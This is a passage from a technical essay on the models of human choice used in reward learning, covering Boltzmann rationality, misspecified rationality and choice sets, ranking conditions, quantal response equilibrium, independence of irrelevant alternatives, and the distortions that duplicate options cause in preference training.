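Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven human users. The demonstration interface was deliberately awkward, moving six steps a second and continuing to slide if the user did nothing. Estimating β improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which users answered almost perfectly. A study of seven people is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

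Part of the paper's theoretical explanation is the canteen calculation, which shows that if a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Another part is wrong as stated. The paper claims that if the person is a perfect optimiser, the true reward has the highest likelihood at any β, so underestimating β is safe. The proof leaves out the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. If the diner always takes the soup, a candidate with values of 2, 0 and 0 gives soup a probability of 79% at β = 1, while the true reward gives it only 67%. The claim does hold in a narrower form. Among candidates that assign the same three values to the dishes in different orders, those that value soup most have the highest likelihood at any positive β.

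The design also made a wrong β matter more than it sometimes would, because Ghosal and colleagues fixed the overall size of the reward vector. Without that constraint, a learner with plenty of data from a true Boltzmann chooser can compensate for too high a β in a single decision like lunch by shrinking all the rewards.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) with a newer method, QVIRL, which infers a probability distribution over action values and derives the rewards from it. They chose four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal, and trained QVIRL with every combination of true and assumed β. They repeated this 30 times, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when the assumed β was lower than the true one. With more data this advantage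 shrank, but a slight underestimate still appeared safer than an overestimate.

Bajgar and colleagues compared the probability that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action, which measures predicted behaviour, not inferred rewards. Their simulated demonstrators were also Boltzmann choosers, so the experiment tests only the effect of a wrong β, not the other ways a model of real people can be wrong. Within those limits, the two studies support erring towards a low β, but only slightly, because the learner learns nothing at β = 0. Horter and colleagues propose using a lower β for questions on which cognitive biases are likely to distort people's answers, instead of one cautious value for all questions.

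### Which actions are available?

Full support applies to every *available* action, so the observer needs to know which actions those are. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop with two packets of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, and the other is cheaper, dull-looking and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

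The observer's list of options can be wrong in two ways. If it leaves out something the person could have done, the model gives that action a probability of zero. This mistake is easy to detect if the person takes that action, because the model had ruled it out. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot in this position should fall back on a safe default behaviour. If the list includes something the person couldn't have done or didn't notice, the observer gets no such warning and treats it as an option the person rejected.

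Freedman and colleagues tested both mistakes in simulated grids containing lava and a goal. The simulated person chose the best path on their own list, and a robot inferred the rewards using a different list. The paper sorts the errors by how the two lists overlap and by whether the best option overall was on the person's list. Regret is the reward lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

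| Class | Robot's list | Best option on the person's list? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns one kind of error into the other. Errors in B3 were occasionally catastrophic. The worst of the 24 trials had a regret of 24.7, about half the total for the class.

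A robot can infer the reverse of a person's preferences when the person chooses the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose the diner always arrives late, when only salad and a stale bread roll are left, and takes the salad because he prefers it to the roll. If the robot doesn't know about the roll and thinks he is choosing from soup, curry and salad, it sees him pick the worst dish every day. At β = 1, ten such lunches favour the reversed reward over the true one by 485 million to one. If the roll had been on the robot's list, his choice would at least have been evidence that he prefers salad to the roll.

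In B2 the robot's list includes everything the person could have chosen. If the person had at least two options of different value, the list must contain something worse than their choice, which limits the damage. The exception is a person who had only one option. The forum post *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* sets this case aside as impractical, but it occurs in the peanut example, where the shopper noticed only one packet.

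Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, which makes the catastrophic class less likely. Full support also favours a long list, but a long list can cause errors of its own. In another of their experiments, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also included a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That extra path led to a regret of 0.67. They also suggest having the robot check its list with the person when a choice looks implausible. With the late diner, the robot would learn more by asking what was left on the counter than by watching ten more lunches.

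### What mistakes reveal

Randomness is something the model has to allow for, but it can also be useful evidence, because how often people make a mistake can show how much worse that option is for them. Suppose two diners choose between soup, curry and salad at lunch. Both value soup at 2 and salad at 0, but the first values curry at 1.5 and the second at 0.5. If both were perfect optimisers, they would eat soup every day and nobody could tell them apart. If both are Boltzmann choosers with β = 1, the first chooses curry at 35% of lunches and the second at 16%.

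The difference between them matters when a choice involves risk. Suppose the soup is running low, and a diner can either have curry now or wait for an even chance of soup or salad. Waiting is worth 1 on average, so the first diner should take the curry and the second should wait. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes the same point about comparisons. If people compare the total rewards of two outcomes without error, their answers reveal only the order of the outcomes, and that order doesn't determine which risks are worth taking.

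*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a general way to compare sources of data. If one kind of data can be calculated from a second kind, the first can't contain more information about the reward than the second. Given enough lunches, an observer can work out a Boltzmann diner's best dish from his choice frequencies, since he takes it most often, but can't work out the frequencies from the best dish. With unlimited data, a Boltzmann chooser therefore reveals more than a perfect optimiser, who always takes the best dish. The extra information makes no difference to an application that only needs to serve the best dish from the same menu.

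With limited data, the amount of randomness matters. At β = 10 the first diner takes curry at only about one lunch in 150, so the observer might wait months for the first informative mistake. At β = 0 the frequencies reveal nothing. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best kind of feedback also depends on β. Demonstrations were the most informative when the simulated person was highly rational, but comparisons were better when the person was very noisy. A comparison can exclude the many options that would reveal little, whereas a noisy demonstrator often picks one of them. (Some systematic biases can also make behaviour more informative.)

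Inferring the size of a preference from how often a person makes mistakes requires an assumption about how mistakes happen. Suppose a person picks one option over another 94% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the options differ in value by 2.75. If the person also answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the same 94% implies a difference of 4.49.

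Economists have the same problem. *Time will tell* (2018) says that noisy choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the noise, and that suitable assumptions can make the same choices support any conclusion. It describes this as well known but rarely stated. Assuming that errors average out to zero isn't enough. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) considers people who both choose between options and state what an option is worth to them. If the only assumption is that the noise in each task averages zero, a single stable preference is compatible with any combination of choices and valuations.

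## Second requirement: better actions are more probable

An observer can't learn preferences from behaviour by assuming only full support, since random choice also satisfies it. Because the ranking condition makes better actions more probable, a diner's choice of soup is evidence that they like soup.

### Two forms and a stronger claim

In its full form, the condition preserves the whole order of the options. For every pair of available actions,

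$$r(a) > r(b) \;\Rightarrow\; P(a \mid r) > P(b \mid r)$$

The weak form requires this only when $a$ is the best action available. Suppose again that soup, curry and salad are worth 2, 1 and 0. A diner who chooses them at 60%, 10% and 30% of lunches satisfies the weak form but not the full one. The diner who chooses the eye-level curry 67% of the time violates both forms.

An observer who knows how often the diner chooses each dish can infer his whole ranking if the full form holds, but can reliably infer only his favourite if just the weak form holds. Knowing the favourite is provably enough for some purposes.

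The full form also excludes far more behaviour than the weak form. For any given reward without ties, the weak form allows a third of the ways to divide probability among three dishes, and the full form allows a sixth. With ten dishes, the weak form allows one in ten and the full form one in 3.6 million.

Neither form specifies how much more probable a better action is. The Boltzmann model does, so it makes a stronger claim. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) discusses an older rule that makes probability proportional to a power of the value. With a power of 1, a diner choosing between soup worth 2 and curry worth 1 takes the soup 67% of the time. If both values rise by 10, he takes it 52% of the time, because the ratio of 12 to 11 is close to 1. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, he takes it 73% of the time in both cases. Goeree and colleagues doubt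 that errors are always independent of scale, since a mistake of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. Both rules satisfy the full ranking condition, so that condition doesn't determine how to convert choice frequencies into strengths of preference.

The condition also isn't a human model by itself, because it doesn't supply the likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs. A diner who chooses the three dishes at 34%, 33.5% and 32.5% of lunches satisfies it, but an observer would need tens of thousands of lunches to establish that order. At the Boltzmann frequencies of 67%, 24% and 9%, a few dozen lunches would usually be enough. To learn at a practical speed, an observer has to assume something about how much more probable better actions are, not just that they are more probable.

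### Why game theorists needed it

Economists reached the same condition while trying to explain mistakes in games. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed *quantal response equilibrium*. In their model, a random shock that averages zero disturbs the value of each option, and the player picks the option that then looks best. Each player also correctly predicts how often the others will choose each option. With one distribution of shocks, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula. The model fitted results from many laboratory experiments that the standard theory of error-free players could not explain.

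Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that a good fit can be very weak evidence for a model. In any game with finitely many options, some set of shocks averaging zero will exactly reproduce any pattern of behaviour that gives every option some probability. This remains true if the shocks to different options must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution. The model rules out some of these patterns only when both restrictions are imposed together.

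An example from Goeree and colleagues shows how easily this happens. Suppose the soup is always worth 2. The curry is worth 1 on average, but a shock adds 2 to its value on 90% of days and subtracts 18 on the other 10%, so the shocks average zero. The diner therefore takes the curry on the 90% of days when it looks better, although the soup is worth twice as much on average.

The theorem covers one person choosing alone, which is the usual case in reward learning. Haile and colleagues point out that in this case choice frequencies from a single menu contain no information about the underlying values, so watching more lunches from the same menu doesn't help. Comparing menus can help if the observer assumes that the distribution of shocks stays the same across menus. Under that assumption, for instance, the curry's share can't fall if only the curry improves.

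Goeree and colleagues wrote their paper in response to an early draft of this result. They put the restrictions directly on the choice probabilities, in four axioms:

1. *Interiority*: every option has a probability above zero, so that the model is consistent with any data.
2. *Continuity*: a tiny change in values never makes a probability jump.
3. *Responsiveness*: if one option improves and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
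4. *Monotonicity*: a better option has a higher probability than a worse one.

Interiority is full support and monotonicity is the full ranking condition, so Shah's two requirements are two of the four axioms. The other two don't follow from them. A diner who takes his best dish 50% of the time, the next 30% and the worst 20%, however large the gaps in quality, satisfies interiority and monotonicity. But his probabilities jump when two dishes swap ranks, and improving his favourite dish doesn't make him more likely to choose it. Conversely, the hurried diner, whose unthinking default favours the eye-level curry, chooses soup 45% of the time, curry 49% and salad 6%. His probabilities satisfy every axiom except monotonicity.

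Goeree and colleagues regard a violation of monotonicity as a weak kind of anti-rationality. They also show that monotonicity is guaranteed if the errors, or shocks, are *exchangeable*, which means that swapping the shocks of any two options leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The errors then don't favour any particular option. This is a strong assumption about people, and it may fail when, for example, a canteen puts the curry at eye level and people's errors favour the curry. Haile and colleagues note that some standard economic models of choice break exchangeability by design, for instance to let similar options have similar shocks.

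In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can check whether players choose better actions more often. An observer trying to infer the reward doesn't know the payoffs and can't make this check. Whenever someone chooses three dishes on one menu with unequal frequencies, some reward ranks the dishes in the same order, so choices from one menu can never refute the ranking condition.

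### Keeping only the order

Goeree later dropped the smoothness that the other axioms required and kept the ordering. *M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) requires players to choose options with higher expected payoffs more often, "without specifying by how much". This gives a set of predictions rather than a single one, and the set contains every prediction obtainable from the four axioms.

Their construction includes a simple rule that uses only the order of the options. With three options, it gives the worst a probability of 1/6, the middle one 2/6 and the best 3/6. If an observer used this rule as a human model, each choice of soup would multiply the odds of the true ranking against the reversed one by 3, and each choice of salad would divide them by 3. Starting from even odds, nine soups and one salad would bring the odds to 6,561 to 1 in favour of the true ranking, but the observer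 would have learned nothing about how much better soup is than curry.

Goeree and Louis tested the idea on five versions of a two-player game. They designed the versions so that several rival theories, including quantal response equilibrium, predicted the same behaviour in all five. Behaviour differed significantly between versions, as M equilibrium allows. This is stronger evidence against the rivals than for M equilibrium. M equilibrium predicts a set that can cover up to a quarter of all possible behaviour in a game of this size, so its predictions are easier to satisfy than a single point.

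Goeree and García-Pola (2023) argue in *S Equilibrium* that the full order is both too permissive and too strict. If one option pays $10 and another pays nothing, any player who takes the $10 more than half the time satisfies M equilibrium. But M equilibrium also requires players to rank options they don't intend to choose. *S Equilibrium* keeps only the weak form and adds a margin, requiring the probability of any inferior option to be less than ε times that of the best one. The researcher sets ε between 0 and 1.

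One of their experiments separates the two forms. Players chose between three options labelled red, blue and yellow, and also stated how often they expected others to choose each. On average they chose yellow 48% of the time, blue 38% and red 14%. Given their average stated beliefs, the expected payoffs were roughly 63 for yellow, 61 for red and 58 for blue. Yellow, the best option, was the most popular, as the weak form requires, but players chose blue, the worst, far more often than red.

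These are averages over people with different beliefs, which weakens the evidence against the full form. In this game, blue is the best choice for a player who expects yellow to be the others' rarest choice. The average could therefore break the order even if every player follows their own ranking. The same caution applies whenever engineers fit a single reward to the pooled choices of many people.

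### Four choice rules

Common choice rules, including some that look much alike, differ in which of the two requirements they meet. The table uses the same three dishes, worth 2, 1 and 0.

| Choice rule | Soup | Curry | Salad | Full support | Weak form | Full form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | yes | yes | yes |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 3% | yes | yes | no |
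| Sparsemax, β = 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0% | no | yes | yes |
| Thompson sampling, unequal uncertainty | 36% | 25% | 39% | yes | no | no |

An ε-greedy diner is as likely to make a large error as a small one, so curry and salad are equally probable. In the early 1990s, economists analysing experiments sometimes modelled errors this way, before they turned to models in which worse errors are rarer.

*Sparsemax* is the straight-line rule that results from replacing Shannon's entropy with the $q = 2$ Tsallis entropy. It multiplies the values by β, subtracts a common threshold, and sets anything negative to zero. At β = 0.5 the scaled values are 1, 0.5 and 0 and the threshold is 0.25, which gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The rule ranks the actions it keeps and ties all the others at zero. Here only the salad gets zero, so the full order holds. A fourth dish worse than the salad would also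 get zero, and that tie would violate the full form of the requirement. At β = 0.25 the rule keeps all three dishes, with probabilities of 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08, so it has full support as well as the full order. Whether sparsemax meets the requirements therefore depends on β and the values.

*Thompson sampling* is a rule for agents that are still learning what their options are worth. The agent holds a probability distribution over the value of each option, draws one value at random from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. If the distributions are bell curves of equal width, options with higher estimated values are always more likely to be chosen, but unequal widths can break this order.

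Suppose the diner has eaten the soup hundreds of times, the curry occasionally and the salad hardly ever. His estimates are still 2, 1 and 0, but their variances are 0.01, 10 and 100. The salad's distribution is so wide that it often produces the highest draw, and he chooses salad most often, at 39% of lunches. If the salad's variance is 10 and the other two are 0.01, he chooses soup 74% of the time, salad 26% and curry almost never. The weak form then holds, but the full form fails. These variances come from Goeree and colleagues, who use them for random shocks. Their paper rounds the resulting probabilities very loosely, but the exact probabilities are also out of order. In 2005 they knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

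The newcomer to the canteen isn't making a mistake, though, because trying the salad tells him something useful for later lunches. An observer who assumes the newcomer already knows what he likes will conclude that salad is his favourite.

### When whole courses of action compete

The hardest case for the ranking condition is a model that sounds almost identical to Boltzmann choice. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply maximum entropy to complete sequences of decisions instead of single actions. Much later work on learning from demonstrations uses this form. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a whole course of action τ with total reward $R(\tau)$ is

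$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp(\beta R(\tau'))}$$

Suppose the canteen has two counters. Counter A serves one dish, worth 1. Counter B serves ten dishes, each worth 0.5. The diner joins a queue and then picks a dish. A is the better choice, because the best he can get at B is 0.5.

There are eleven complete courses of action. At β = 1, the one through A has a weight of $e^{1}$, or 2.72. Each of the ten through B has a weight of $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, and together they have 16.49. So

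$$P(A) = \frac{2.72}{2.72 + 16.49} \approx 14\%$$

A Boltzmann model on action values compares only two numbers, 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and gives

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{0.5}} \approx 62\%$$

The model over whole courses assigns a probability of about 6/7 to the diner joining the worse queue. Just two dishes at counter B would make B more likely than A. With ten dishes at B, A becomes more likely once β exceeds about 4.6. But for any fixed β, adding enough dishes worth 0.5 to counter B makes B more likely again.

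Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the approach to settings where chance also affects the outcome. There is no chance in the canteen example, so the newer model gives the same 14%. It works backwards from the last decision and assigns each earlier position a *soft value*,

$$V = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_a \exp(\beta\, Q(a))$$

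where $Q(a)$ is the value of each action available there, calculated in the same way. Counter B's soft value is 0.5 + ln 10, or 2.80, against 1 for counter A. The extra 2.30 is the entropy of choosing evenly among ten dishes.

Pitis interprets this extra term as an option premium, the value to an agent of making a choice itself instead of having an outcome imposed on it. If the diner values choice at that rate, B is the better counter for him and the model correctly treats it as the likelier choice. But the formula includes the premium even if he doesn't, and a diner who cares only about what he eats gains nothing from nine more dishes worth 0.5.

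The two models can lead an observer to opposite conclusions about which food the diner prefers, even from the same lunches. Suppose he joins queue B at 80% of lunches and queue A at the rest, and the observer knows that the ten dishes at B are equally good but not how they compare with the one dish at A. Under the action-value model, the dishes at B are better by 1.39. Under the whole-course model, the dish at A is better by 0.92, because he chooses it at 20% of lunches, more than the one in eleven expected if all the dishes were equally good.

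The whole-course model satisfies the ranking condition for whole courses, since it assigns 14% to the better course, through A, and 8.6% to each course through B. The action-value model can fail that condition. If the ten dishes at B were worth 1.1 each, it would assign 47.5% to A and about 5.2% to each dish at B, although every dish at B is better than the one at A. The requirement that better actions be more probable must therefore specify whether an action is the next step or the whole plan. A diner who decides on a dish at his desk is closer to the whole-course model, while one who picks the counter first, expecting to choose sensibly when he gets there, is closer to the action-value model.

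*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses perfectly optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy behaviour as three separate models. This separation is useful because the last two share an exponential formula, which makes it easy to mistake a guarantee about one for a guarantee about the other.

The reversal can also happen without a long menu. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) study artificial agents whose objective adds an entropy bonus to reward. In their simplest example, an agent first moves into a good position or a bad one. From the good position, a precise move within a tenth of the available range gives a reward of 1, and any other move gives −20. From the bad position, every move gives −1. The bad position leaves the agent ten times as much room, which adds ln 10, or 2.30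 again, in entropy. That outweighs the difference of about 2 in reward, so the agent's first choice favours the bad position. A standard entropy-seeking algorithm learned the wrong first move, while an algorithm without the entropy bonus learned the right one.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for problems with continuous actions. By inserting steps after any decision they choose, they can give the entropy-seeking agent any probabilities at that decision without changing which action is truly best there. The failure remains even after training has fully converged.

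Their subject is training machines, but the mathematics also applies when the same formula serves as a human model. Such a model predicts that people will avoid tasks that leave little room for error. If someone regularly carries a full bowl of soup across a crowded canteen when many more forgiving options are available, the model will overestimate how much they like soup.

### What "better" refers to

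The ranking condition also needs a standard by which one action is better than another. Suppose the diner usually likes soup best and takes it today, not knowing that the cook has oversalted it. He picked the best action given what he believed, but the curry was the better choice given the true consequences.

Game theorists distinguish these two standards. In M equilibrium, a player's choices follow the ranking of payoffs under the player's own beliefs, and a second condition requires that ranking to match the true one. Goeree and García-Pola relax the second condition, so that beliefs need only identify the best option correctly. In their experiments, 78% of the stated beliefs did. In the remaining cases, a player who chose the best option according to their own beliefs would have picked the wrong one, even though the game was small and every payoff was shown on the screen.

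Judging actions by what the person believed makes the ranking condition easier to accept, because acting from ignorance no longer violates it. But it also makes the condition harder to use for reward learning, because the observer has to know what the diner believed about the soup. An observer who knows about the salt and assumes the diner did too will infer that he likes salty food. Likewise, the man eating cake in Shah's example may care a great deal about living longer and not know what cake does to him.

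A third standard is what the person would endorse on reflection. Suppose the diner knows that the soup is salty and that his doctor has told him to avoid salt. He takes the soup because he wants it at the counter, but that evening he wishes he had taken the salad. His choice matched what he wanted at the time but not his considered preferences. A machine meant to help him should probably learn his considered preferences, but his choices at lunch match those less closely than they match his wants at the counter.

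The same question arises for the random-shock models. In the example where the diner takes curry on 90% of days, the shocks might be errors of perception, in which case he is usually mistaken about what he wants. If they are instead real changes of appetite, he takes the better dish every day, even though the soup is better for him on average over the long run. Goeree and colleagues allow either interpretation, and both give the same choice frequencies.

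If the standard for a "better" action is too close to behaviour, the ranking condition is true by definition, as in the axioms of Braun and colleagues. A standard closer to what would actually be good for the person makes the inferred reward more useful, but it takes more evidence to believe that the person chooses in line with that standard.

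## Similar and duplicate options: the independence assumption

Full support and the ranking condition also allow models other than Boltzmann, such as sparsemax with a low β. Deriving the Boltzmann formula requires a further assumption about whether the odds between two options depend on the rest of the menu.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to be the same on every menu that contains both. A Boltzmann diner with β = 1 takes soup 2.72 times as often as curry, whether or not the canteen also has salad. An ε-greedy diner with ε = 0.1 violates IIA, because the ratio is 28 with salad on the menu and 19 without it.

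When all probabilities are above zero, IIA is equivalent to the *Luce rule*:

$$P(a \mid M) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in M} v(b)}$$

Here $M$ is the menu, and $v(a)$ is a positive number for option $a$ that is the same on every menu. The rule doesn't specify how $v$ depends on reward. If all rewards are positive, $v$ could be the reward itself, which gives the older power rule that Goeree and colleagues discussed. So IIA and Shah's two requirements still don't single out the Boltzmann model.

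### From ratios to an exponential

Pitis uses a stronger version of IIA, in which the ratio depends only on the difference between the two action values:

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \psi\big(Q(a) - Q(b)\big)$$

This excludes the power rule, because adding 10 to every value changes that rule's ratios. Pitis justifies the stronger version by pointing out that the zero point of the value scale is arbitrary.

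With at least three actions, the function ψ has to be an exponential. The ratio of soup to salad equals the ratio of soup to curry times the ratio of curry to salad, so for any two differences in value

$$\psi(d_1 + d_2) = \psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)$$

If a difference of 1 gives a ratio of $k$, a difference of 2 must give $k^2$ and a difference of ½ must give $\sqrt{k}$. The same reasoning gives $k^d$ for every fraction $d$. The ranking condition makes ψ increasing, so $k$ is greater than 1 and the result extends to all other numbers. Writing $k$ as $e^\beta$ gives the Boltzmann model, with a positive β and full support.

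This first step of Pitis's theorem is a classical argument that Luce also used. The later steps concern the value of a whole menu and need another assumption, *Value IIA*, which Pitis calls strong. Under Value IIA, an action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it. This assumption leads to the soft value that made the counter with ten dishes attractive, but a Boltzmann model on ordinary action values doesn't need it.

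Unlike Luce, Pitis doesn't offer the axioms as a description of people. The theorem shows what follows if a chooser satisfies IIA, but it doesn't establish that people do.

### Why pairs leave the curve open

The argument for the exponential fails when there are only two options, because there is no third option to link the ratios. Any increasing function of the difference in value is then consistent with IIA, provided the two probabilities add up to one. IIA therefore gives no reason to prefer the Bradley-Terry curve for pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers.

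The main rival to Bradley-Terry is an older model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Like McKelvey and Palfrey's model, it adds random noise to each option's value, and the noise comes from a bell curve. If both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model predict that the diner picks soup over curry 73% of the time when soup's value is higher by 1, then when it is higher by 2, Bradley-Terry predicts 88% and Thurstone's model predicts 89%. An observer would need thousands of comparisons to tell the two models apart.

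The models' predictions diverge when the right answer is obvious. At a difference of 6, Bradley-Terry predicts a wrong answer about once in 400 comparisons, and Thurstone's model about once in 9,000. A single careless answer is therefore much stronger evidence against the true reward under Thurstone's model.

Comparisons can test the Luce rule if they cover several overlapping pairs. Under the rule, odds multiply, so odds of 2.72 for soup over curry and for curry over salad imply odds of 7.39 for soup over salad. Thurstone's model gives about 8.2 from the same two odds. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that the classical tests assume data on every menu or every pair, while real datasets usually cover neither. Their paper gives conditions that work for any collection of menus.

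### The noise that produces IIA

Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley showed that Thurstone's approach can also produce the Luce rule if the noise has a *Gumbel* distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the high side. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proves that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only Gumbel noise produces the Luce rule when people choose from triples as well as pairs. Other distributions also work when people choose only from pairs.

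Yellott also offered an intuitive reason to expect Gumbel noise. If someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The highest of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by ln 10, so every drink gets the same advantage. With bell-curve noise, the highest of ten draws varies less than a single draw, so the favourite drink would win more often.

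This argument works only if the copies are spread evenly. If the café puts out ten coffees, one tea and one milk, only coffee gets the ln 10 advantage. The model treats each cup as a separate chance for coffee to appeal, but someone who doesn't want coffee is unlikely to choose it just because there are ten cups.

### Red buses and blue buses

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. *Debreu's choice model* describes a version in which a commuter chooses between a car and a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. The red bus should take half of the blue bus's share and none of the car's, so if the commuter took the car half the time before, the shares should become 50% for the car and 25% for each bus. The Luce rule instead gives each option a third.

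A variant in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) also creates a problem for the ranking condition. A traveller picks a bus over a train 60% of the time, whatever the bus's colour. When the choice is between the train and three buses of different colours, the traveller takes each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. Under the Luce rule, the train would get 18%. If we take the pairwise choices to show that each bus is better than the train, the ranking condition fails for individual vehicles, because the traveller takes the train twice as often as any one bus. The condition still holds for kinds of vehicle, since the buses together get 60%.

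Duplicates also distort inferences about reward. In the example of salad on blue and white plates, listing the plates separately with β still at 1 raises the predicted share of salad from 9% to 16.5%. If the diner still takes salad 9% of the time, each colour has a share of only 4.5%, so the observer infers a reward of −0.69 for salad instead of 0. In general, listing an option $n$ times lowers its inferred reward by $\ln(n)/\beta$, and observing more lunches doesn't correct the error.

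In language, an option can have an almost unlimited number of duplicates. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A Boltzmann rule gives each reply a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrased message gets 91% and the distinct one 9%. If the ten paraphrases counted as one option, each message would get 50%.

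### Discounting similar options

Gul and colleagues handle duplicates with an *attribute rule*, in which the person first picks an attribute, such as "bus" or "train", using a Luce rule, and then picks an option that has it. Three buses therefore share the probability of the "bus" attribute. The rule also covers options that partly overlap. In one of their examples, an airline flies to two destinations and two rivals each fly to a different one of them. A traveller who is indifferent between the destinations chooses the larger airline 75% of the time against either rival and 50% of the time against both. Given the same 75%, the Luce rule would predict 60% against both.

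Robots face a harder version of the problem, because the possible paths of a robot arm form a continuum and nearly every path has close neighbours. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, adapt the attribute rule to this case. Their model, LESS, divides the usual exponential weight by a measure of how crowded the path's neighbourhood is:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\xi))}{\int s(\xi, \xi')\, d\xi'}$$

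Here ξ is a path, $R(\xi)$ its reward, and $s$ a similarity score that is highest for paths with identical features and falls as their features become more different. Two identical paths each get half the weight, and a path unlike any other keeps nearly all of its weight.

Bobu and colleagues tested LESS on people recruited online, who chose routes around an obstacle on a grid. When one good route went left and one went right, 47.5% of participants chose left. A separate group of 37 people saw two additional routes on the right, similar to the first and equally short. The Boltzmann model predicted that the left route's share would drop to 23%, and LESS predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, significantly different from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 57%. The result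 is good evidence against treating the three right-hand routes as unrelated, but weak evidence that people discount similar routes as fully as LESS does.

In simulations, each model inferred rewards better when the simulated person followed that model. The Boltzmann model learned too little from demonstrations in crowded regions, where the path shown had many similar alternatives, and too much from demonstrations in sparse regions.

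In the next experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Their tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, or away from their own bodies. A computer can't list every possible path, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of paths. The participants' true rewards were unknown, so the experiment measured whether each method reached similar conclusions from different samples, as a robust method should. On the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, and the two were about equal with 300 or more.

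The result reversed when Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 demonstrations: LESS was less consistent than the Boltzmann model at the smallest sample size. They suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated the Boltzmann inference and kept it stable. But stable inference can still be wrong, and without the true rewards this experiment can't show which model was more accurate.

### Duplicates in feedback training

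*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) shows that duplicate options can cause a chatbot's training to reward the less popular answer. In its simplest example, 60% of annotators like one kind of reply and 40% like another. Each annotator sees three replies, two of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. The majority splits its votes between its two replies, so they get 30% each and the minority's reply gets 40%. A Boltzmann model fitted to these choices gives the minority's reply the highest reward, by ln(4/3) (about 0.29). If the annotators had seen one reply of each kind, the majority's reply would have had the higher reward, by 0.41.

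For lists of any length, the reversal occurs when the majority's preferred kind of reply makes up a larger share of the replies in mixed lists, those containing both kinds, than the majority does of the annotators. Each kind always makes up half of a mixed pair, so a majority can't lose this way when annotators compare two replies. But if a chatbot produces the majority's kind 80% of the time and annotators see four replies at once, that kind makes up 66% of the average mixed list. This exceeds the 60% of annotators who prefer it, so the learned reward favours the minority's kind.

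Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect with real language models. They asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, took short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4, and used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. These annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, however many answers they saw. A reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. A model trained on lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers was right less than half the time. The experiment used one question and deliberately unbalanced lists, so it shows the failure can happen at a practical scale, but not how often it does.

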